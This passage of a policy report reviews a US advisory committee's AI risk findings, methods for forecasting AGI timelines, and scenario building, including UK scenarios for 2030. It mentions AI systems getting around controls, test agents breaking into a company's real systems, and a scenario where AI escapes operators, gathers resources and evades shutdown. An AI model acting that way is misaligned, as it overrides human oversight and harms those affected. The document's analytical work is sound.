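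The only comment NIST lists for the committee's October meeting also came from someone worried about advanced AI. In *NAIAC Public Comment*, Larsen (2023) wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that there was a significant chance of very dangerous AI systems within 3 to 10 years. That period runs from October 2026 to 2033.

### The four findings

The committee published NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) in October, less than three months after the hearing. It described the paper as the first in a series based on the AI Futures group's public hearings, and set out four findings:

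1. Threats can come from malicious use, from unintended consequences, and from people or AI systems getting around safety measures.
2. AI can cause economic and social harm, for example through lost jobs, greater inequality, invasions of privacy and deepfakes.
3. AI can pose catastrophic risks. The group listed "uncontrolled growth", in which AI acts in ways its developers don't fully understand, as well as the destabilisation of democracy, threats to national security, and manipulation that divides society.
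4. Experts have suggested a range of remedies, including flexible regulation, research, international cooperation, public education, and "kill switches" for AI systems that go out of control.

The first finding is the most useful because it separates harms by cause. A language model can write an advertisement or a scam equally well, so the danger depends on the user. A system that a social media company trains to get more clicks may divide society even though nobody wanted that. These problems need different remedies, since catching scammers will not make the social media system less divisive.

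The group pointed out that studies of how many jobs are "exposed" to AI do not show how many will disappear, because a market can grow as its costs fall. AI also helps some weaker workers catch up. The group worried that inequality could rise sharply even as productivity grew, unless the government tracked changes in the labour market and prepared policies such as retraining and wage insurance.

The group cited much weaker evidence for the gravest risks. Its source for the claim that AI could act unpredictably as it became more sophisticated was a *Forbes Advisor* list of AI statistics. Its source for the claim that AI systems might find ways around their own controls was a newspaper article about researchers who had defeated the controls of chatbots. That is a different problem, because people, rather than the AI, were getting around the controls. The group could instead have set out the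 reasoning of two scientists who had studied loss of control and had just briefed it.

The group's paper softened Bengio's advice. Like his statement, it included flexible regulation and a mix of open and classified research. But it left out his estimates of 1 to 3 years and 5 years and gave none of its own, so a president who read it would have learned that experts were worried about loss of control, but not that one of the most prominent thought it might be five years away. The paper also didn't mention China, although talks with China were Bengio's first priority. It referred only to working with countries "beyond the traditional U.S. allies".

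### "Long-term" as "not yet seen"

The group divided AI risks into near-term and long-term. Its near-term examples were bias and discrimination, misuse in surveillance, and possible job losses in some sectors. Its long-term examples were a growing concentration of power, superintelligent AI acting against human values, and autonomous weapons that change warfare without proper oversight.

The group classed a risk as "long-term" if it had not yet appeared in society. This definition doesn't depend on a date or a level of capability, so it avoids arguments about when AGI will arrive, and anyone can reclassify a risk once it appears. But officials can't use it to judge how much time they have. A risk that will appear next spring and one that will appear in 2060 are both "long-term", although the first needs action now and the second may need only research.

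The group added that long-term risks are more uncertain "by definition" because they are not present today, but a future risk can be more certain than a present one. Engineers can be fairly sure that a neglected dam will fail, while researchers still dispute how far social media has divided society after two decades of use.

### How the group handled disagreement

The group acknowledged that experts disagreed about which risks matter, when the long-term ones might arrive, how likely they are and whether any threaten human existence. It also noted disagreement about whether AI with superhuman abilities is feasible. But it did not name anyone who held these views, give the range of estimates or explain what evidence would change a sceptic's mind.

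The same vagueness makes it hard to see that two of the suggested remedies conflict. One was to attach risk to the uses of AI rather than to the technology, and the other was to require licences for certain AI systems. A government following the first idea would regulate a hospital that uses a language model for diagnosis and mostly leave the developer alone, while a licensing requirement could let it stop the developer from releasing the model. The first idea generally suits companies that build general-purpose models, which employed three of the group's members. The group put both ideas in one paragraph without saying who had proposed them or that a government might have to choose between them.

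Vague text is easier for a committee with 20 or more members to accept, but it gives officials little help with the choices they have to make.

### Checking the risks three years later

Some of the listed risks were already happening in 2023. The group noted, for example, that people were bypassing chatbots' safeguards. Other risks became much clearer afterwards. The group warned that people would use AI for phishing and scams, and in January 2025 NAIAC reported that widely available AI tools were making identity theft, scams, blackmail and stalking worse. The New Hampshire calls were an example of the election deepfakes the group had warned about.

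The group warned that AI systems might find their own ways around controls. The article it cited was about something else, but the group was right to list this risk. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

There is no publicly confirmed case of other risks, such as a superintelligent system acting against human values or an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped create. This is weak evidence about whether the group was right, because the group did not say when such events might occur.

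Many items are too vague to check. The group wrote that some jobs will be lost and others created, which happens every year with or without AI. It wrote that autonomous weapons "could change the nature of warfare" but did not say what change would count, and a claim that something "could" happen is almost impossible to disprove. It also gave no measure for the concentration of power, such as a few companies' share of the world's computing capacity. A specific forecast, such as a one-fifth fall in American call centre employment by 2028, might have been wrong, but it would have given the Labor Department something to watch and prepare for.

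### The statement on existential risk

In the same month, the full NAIAC issued the two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). The members wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society".

In its statement, the committee warned against focusing on existential risk at the expense of present harms and future benefits, but it did not ask anyone to protect work on existential risk from neglect. It also did not say whether the risk was real, so people who thought it was fantasy could sign, as could those who thought it was urgent but not the only problem.

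The statement was part of a public argument about AI. Democracy Now! broadcast a debate, *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, in which Bengio appeared alongside Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had briefed NAIAC in June 2023. Rights groups were warning at the time that AI was building existing oppression into new systems.

Those who would put present harms first point out that officials have limited time and money. Someone who loses a job offer because of biased software has already been harmed, and an agency can investigate the software, measure the bias and often act under existing law. It cannot do any of this for a system that does not exist. Some critics also suspect that companies talk about distant dangers to draw attention away from the products they sell today.

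People who worry about long-term risks reply that waiting for a risk to appear is a poor plan when the defences take years to build and the damage may be irreversible. They also question whether the two kinds of work compete, since better ways to test AI models can reveal both bias and dangerous abilities. The AI Futures group observed that many catastrophic risks are familiar ones taken to an extreme.

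Whether present harms and long-term risks compete for attention depends on the policy. A fund for model testing can help with both. But Bengio's classified laboratories would not help the rejected job applicant, and auditing hiring software would do little to stop a rogue AI. If both efforts need the same experts or budget, the government has to choose between them.

NAIAC's own work shows little sign that long-run risk crowded out other topics, and if any topic was short of attention, it was the long run. The committee heard 20 speakers in three sessions on civil rights in June 2023, compared with three on the main panel in August. Only two of the 33 NAIAC documents in NIST's archive have titles about future or existential risk, and one of those is the two-sentence statement. Titles are a crude measure, and some of the papers on AI safety also bear on advanced systems. The critics were also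 talking about national politics and the press, where the balance may have been different.

### What became a recommendation

NAIAC classed the findings on future risks as "non-decisional", which means that they explain an issue without making recommendations. It did not formally advise the President to act on them.

Such a paper could lead to formal advice. In September 2023, members of a different working group proposed a way for agencies to protect civil rights when using NIST's framework for managing AI risks, in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). They said they were not speaking for the full committee. A month later, NAIAC adopted a recommendation with the same title, asking agencies to define algorithmic discrimination in their own fields and build the skills to act against it.

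The AI Futures paper had no follow-up of this kind, although the committee recommended related measures, including a system for reporting harm from AI. A finding that something might go wrong is hard to turn into a recommendation, because an official needs to know which agency should act, what it should do and by when. The group's fourth finding includes none of these details.

The work on AI's benefits went further. On 29 September 2023 NAIAC heard about uses of AI in climate work, education and medicine. It held two panels on AI for science in early 2024, with speakers from Google, Microsoft, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and several universities. In May it published findings on science and medicine, and then formal recommendations on scientific progress.

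NAIAC does not name the working group behind these papers. AI Futures is the most likely source of the science and medicine findings, because it had promised a series on both opportunities and risks. Science was an easier subject for formal advice because federal agencies already fund a lot of research, so the committee could ask them to fund more or to spend the money differently.

### The draft for the new administration

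NAIAC approved a draft report for the new president on 28 January 2025, eight days after he took office, according to MeriTalk. The draft covered ten areas: the workforce, AI literacy, education, science, health, government, small business, governance, AI for the American people, and law enforcement.

The members chose topics to match the administration's stated priorities and described their proposals as "near-term actionable steps". These included a national AI literacy campaign, a summit on AI and American prosperity, and a task force to help small businesses. In footnotes, NAIAC linked its priorities to executive orders from Trump's first term.

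Some of the proposals would still help with more advanced AI. NAIAC asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested AI models. The institute's budget was about $10 million, while venture capital investment in AI over the previous five years totaled about $290 billion. NAIAC also wanted research into testing AI agents and robots, a strategy for helping workers whom AI displaces, and an international network of teams to respond to AI incidents.

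But the draft did not cover what AI might be able to do in five or ten years, or how its proposals should change if progress sped up. The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared only in an appendix listing the committee's legal duties. One of the duties Congress had assigned was to advise on the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", so the draft lacked an assessment that Congress had asked for.

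This choice has a reasonable defence. A new administration was more likely to read a short list of things it could do in its first year than a discussion of AGI. The members also hoped to start a longer conversation, in which they could have raised AGI later. They had little time for it, because nearly all their terms ended in April 2025, three months after the draft.

It is unclear whether anyone has replaced them. Because NAIAC does not expire after two years, it can legally exist without any members. The terms on its law enforcement subcommittee ran until March 2026. NIST's archive now links to copies of NAIAC's papers that the Internet Archive saved on 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration. Readers can still find the AI Futures group's findings there and compare its warnings with events, but no one has a duty to update the findings.

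## How the group would estimate what is coming and when

Yoshua Bengio gave the AI Futures working group a date for losing control of AI, but the group left it out of its findings. A successor group that wanted to publish dates could use four kinds of evidence: trends in what AI systems can do, surveys of experts, forecasting websites open to anyone, and models that calculate when AI will reach a milestone. The available dates range from 2027 to 2116, but many are for different events.

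### Extending a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the task horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours measure how hard the task is for a person.

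If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after t days is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in days. Suppose the group wants to know when the horizon will grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours. That is a 10.4-fold increase, which takes log2(10.4), or about 3.4, doublings. The answer then depends on d, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three values for it, depending on how far back the trend starts. METR first measured a model at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, so the dates below count from 1 April.

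| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 days | Late January 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 443 days | Mid-June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days | Late January 2028 |

Changing the starting year therefore changes the answer by a year. The faster rates reflect how developers work now, but they are based on few models and may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. In this view, developers made quick gains by devoting more of their computing budget to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and they will run out of room to increase that share once it is large.

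In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may partly explain both of the faster doubling times.

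### Readings above 16 hours and the 50% standard

METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable because its test has too few long tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take.

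With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis change the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was only about 5 hours, METR's margin of error ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

The starting point of the extrapolation is less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, redid METR's calculation in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's figures for how long tasks take people are all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates in the table by 107 to 236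 days.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, so a group starting now should redo the arithmetic with the new results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A 50% success rate also leaves out most of what an employer would want to know. An agent with an even chance at each step of a ten-step project would finish the project about one time in a thousand. METR also found that, among tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew in advance which tasks GPT-5 would always complete could safely give it those, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

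The horizon is shorter if the group demands more reliability. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that reached 16 hours, has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Making up the difference would take two more doublings, so models would reliably complete tasks a working month long roughly six to thirteen months later. METR doesn't estimate a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

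METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than the work in most jobs. Each comes with complete instructions, and a computer can check the result. A budget analyst, by contrast, has to know which colleague to ask and what last year's minister objected to.

### An index that combines many tests

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid relying on one set of tasks. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, based on which models do well on which tests. Epoch set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, and Epoch estimated that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

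Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on this scale correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's rate for models since 2023. The match is weak confirmation, though, because the rule comes from the same models.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection to trend lines. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has equal units. A gain from 150 to 155 on such a measure might be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 160 to 165. Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the measure.

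### Asking experts and crowds

Surveys can cover topics that tests can't measure and that trends therefore miss. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research project AI Impacts ran in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The researchers gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks, but they are 69 years apart.

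A one-off survey can't show whether its respondents are good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, questions the same panel of experts repeatedly over three years. It also questions superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. An average date would hide both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each of these accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts.

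In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thinks is 80% likely. The experts therefore give AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%.

The wording of the panel's questions has caused problems before. One question offered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and the forum post *A major flaw* objected that respondents could not choose "none of these". Another critic pointed out that panellists were predicting which scenario the panel would later pick, rather than estimating how likely each scenario was. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists answering the AGI question are also predicting the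 panel's later judgement, because AGI counts as having arrived when most panellists agree that it has.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lets anyone give a probability and change it at any time, and then combines the answers. On 26 July 2026, its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Metaculus fixes the conditions for each event in advance, which makes the forecasts easy to score. The weaker system must hold a convincing conversation, solve language puzzles, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one must, among other things, assemble a model car from written instructions, a task that matters little to a government. Participants also choose whether to join, and people who expect dramatic change may be more likely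 to do so.

### Building a model

An explicit model breaks a forecast into assumptions that others can change. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published one of the most detailed models. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power behind an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute AI needs to reach a milestone and how quickly developers will get there, allowing for AI's help with the research.

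One milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At first, the forecasters used METR's horizons to estimate when the milestone would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to reach the milestone, or whether any horizon would be enough.

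The forecasters now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. If engineers work 1.4 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.4. After three doublings it is 3.2, and engineers work 4.2 times as fast. The forecasters extend this trend until it reaches the uplift they would expect from an Automated Coder. Uplift is closer than a test score to the event they care about, but companies' measurements of it are much less reliable than METR's horizons.

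In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

### The event behind each date

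| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR trend, extended above | An agent completes half of the software tasks that take a person 167 hours | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including a video game | August 2028 |
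| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
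| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from differences in definitions. AI Impacts asked the same group of researchers both of its questions, and the change in wording alone moved the date by 69 years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked two kinds of forecaster the same question, and their answers were three years apart. The AI Impacts events also include physical work, so they require capable robots, while a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at one profession.

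But some of the disagreement is real. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, uses the AI Futures Project's definition and has read the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Whether the 2027 and 2050 dates conflict depends largely on how quickly AI would learn other jobs after automating AI research. If an AI that can do the work of the best AI researchers would soon learn to do the work of lawyers and accountants too, the dates contradict each other. If those jobs depend on judgement and private knowledge that AI would take decades to acquire, both could be right. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by asking its panel about the AI Futures Project's milestone as well as AGI.

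### Scoring forecasts

A group can check whether its forecasters deserve trust by scoring their forecasts. The most common method is the Brier score. For each question, the scorer squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the results over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

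In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 forecasters, which Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems did so in July 2025. The scores were:

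- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both scores are very poor, and the superforecasters' is worse because they were more confident. But events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so a group would need dozens of questions to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

People who follow AI for a living have underestimated it too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 early that year. The trend at the time implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Weeks later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, because her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

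Other forecasters have instead overestimated how fast AI would improve. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the team began writing, as his co-author Eli Lifland said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), so it is fair to grade the scenario as a forecast. One early prediction was that the best AI score on a set of real software problems would rise from about 64% at publication to 85% by the end of August 2025. The real figure that month was about 75%, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), so AI had made about half the predicted gain.

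Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By November the project thought that one part of the scenario was happening earlier than predicted. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. But this calculation relies on METR's guess about a single company.

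### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All the forecasts for 2027 depend on how much AI is helping to build its successors. METR did the most thorough outside study of this at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team there, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

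METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the yearly gain on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from about 15 points to about 29. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

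The evidence is weaker than "twice as fast" suggests. METR's estimate from the index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain.

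Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

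Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Users of its best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company would not be working 12 times as fast, because some work does not speed up. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

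If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, progress would be faster but steady. Progress would become self-sustaining only if each new model, with little help from people, sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

That does not seem to be happening yet. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers rather than working alone. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, agents working on their own finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

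Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement, as it is in choosing what to study next. METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam concludes that the well-known trend lines overstate how well AI does real work. Using company data, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an experienced employee may be up to ten times faster. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap, so his warning against applying test results directly to workplaces holds.

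His figures describe the level of ability, but the rate of change is less reassuring. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and was not confident. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought that Anthropic's July 2026 models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. So AI is probably speeding up AI research, by an uncertain amount, and nobody outside the companies can rule out that the process will become self-sustaining in 2027.

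### What the group can responsibly write down

A single date for AGI would give officials false confidence, but "experts disagree" would be no help to them at all. The group could publish an entry like this one, in which the numbers are invented:

> Members' estimates of the chance that, by the end of 2028, a leading AI company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI range from 10% to 70%, with a median of 35%. These estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The median would rise to 50% if OpenAI reports by July 2027 that agents finish over 60% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own, and fall to 25% if the reported figure is under 40%. The group will next revise its estimates on 30 April 2027.

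The group should choose which event to forecast based on the decision the forecast will inform. The Pentagon has good reason to ask about automated AI research, since a rival that achieved it first might pull ahead quickly. The Labor Department would learn more from a forecast about particular occupations. The group should print the event's full definition beside each forecast.

The group should publish the range because different officials need different parts of it. Someone planning a power station wants to know how likely it is that demand never comes, while someone planning defences against an AI-run cyberattack cares more about the early dates. The range should come from estimates that members write down separately before discussing them. Otherwise, the most senior member may set the number for everyone.

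The forecast includes the condition about a slowdown because governments and companies can change the outcome. If the group's warning persuaded Congress to limit AI development, the event might not happen by 2028, and critics would call the forecast a false alarm. If the group had stated the condition, it could fairly say that the forecast no longer applied. The group should also estimate how likely a slowdown is, since officials have to plan for what will actually happen.

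A few questions in each report should have answers within a year, such as next summer's success rate on OpenAI's research tasks. The group could then give each member a Brier score long before their forecasts for 2040 can be checked. Members who forecast the next year well may still be wrong about 2040, but the group should give less weight to the forecasts of a member who is badly wrong every year.

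The group would have to revise its forecasts often. In August 2026 the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and less than three months later all of them thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. The Pentagon's committee will keep meeting after it reports to Congress, so it could update its forecasts at each meeting and send the changes to the congressional committees that received its report.

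## How scenarios and exercises are built and used

An advisory group can write several scenarios and test a plan against each. It can also put officials in a room and have them respond to an invented crisis. Both methods help officials find out whether their plans would still work if an event happened, which a forecast of the event's odds doesn't show. Neither method needs a probability, so a group can use both even when its experts can't agree on one.

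### Building a set of scenarios

Scenario writers start with a decision, such as whether the Pentagon should build its own data centres for advanced AI or rent computing power from companies. Without one, they could list hundreds of facts about the future but couldn't tell which ones matter.

Next they list the driving forces, which are the developments that could change how the decision turns out, such as chip prices, electricity supply and new laws. Some of these are fairly predictable and belong in the background of every scenario. Those that are both important and hard to predict are the critical uncertainties, and the writers give each one a few possible values:

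| Critical uncertainty | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Capability growth | Slow, steady, fast |
| Who holds the leading systems | A few companies, many developers, a government |
| International relations | Cooperation, rivalry |
| Public acceptance of AI | High, low |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, far too many to use. The writers therefore compare each value with every value of the other three factors, which makes 37 pairs, and ask whether both could be true at once. Three pairs might fail:

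1. Fast growth with many developers. Most developers could not afford the computing power that such growth would probably take. Removing this pair eliminates 4 combinations and leaves 32.
2. Slow growth with a government in control. A government has little reason to take over an industry that is disappointing its investors. This eliminates another 4 and leaves 28.
3. A government in control with international cooperation. Other states would probably treat the takeover as the start of an arms race. Six combinations contain this pair, but 2 of them are already gone, so 24 remain.

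These checks depend on judgement. Someone who thinks several countries might run the leading systems jointly would reject the third check and put 4 combinations back. The writers should publish their reason for each check so that readers can decide which ones to reject.

The writers then choose a handful of the 24 for contrast. One simple rule is that any two scenarios must differ in at least two factors, and that every value must appear somewhere. These five pass:

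| Scenario | Growth | Holder | Relations | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled boom | Slow | A few companies | Cooperation | Low |
| Cheap AI everywhere | Slow | Many developers | Rivalry | High |
| Shared progress | Steady | Many developers | Cooperation | High |
| Resented giants | Steady | A few companies | Rivalry | Low |
| State project | Fast | A government | Rivalry | High |

The writers turn each row into a story that starts today. In "Resented giants", for example, anger about electricity bills leads counties to refuse new data centres, and the few companies that already have sites pull ahead. Writing the story also tests the combination, which can look fine in a table even when nobody can think of events that would lead to it.

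The Pentagon can now test whether to rent or build against the five scenarios. Renting works well in "Cheap AI everywhere", where many sellers compete, but in "Resented giants" a few companies can charge what they like. If the Pentagon builds, it ends up with half-empty halls in "Stalled boom". A small site with land and power connections for expansion might do tolerably well in all five.

Finally, the writers look for early signs of which future is arriving. Counties refusing more data centres would point towards the two scenarios with low acceptance, while a government order restricting sales of a leading model would point towards "State project". Rising scores on AI tests would do little to help the Pentagon tell the scenarios apart, because scores rise in all of them.

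### The UK's five futures for 2030

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, has built two sets of AI scenarios. Officials wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 to inform that year's AI Safety Summit. With help from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. They described two extremes for each group, which makes 32 combinations. After checking every extreme against every other, they kept 13 combinations, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

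The officials left out any new action by the UK government, because a scenario in which the government has already solved a problem can't test its policy on that problem. They also left out any largely favourable future. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which the scenarios excluded.

In June 2026 the office published a rewritten set, Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It now treats the loss of jobs separately from the use of AI, which makes six uncertainties. Officials scored each from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the plausible extremes for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI far better than that of 2026. These are the scores in the main text, though the charts and an annex differ slightly in places:

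| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all code but still can't match skilled people at open-ended work. Many organisations limit what it may do on their behalf, and a fall in the value of AI companies briefly holds back the economy.

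AI capability is the same in the Open Frontier scenario, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI. Some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

AI is also equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it can do most of what a remote worker can. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, firms automate quickly, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs.

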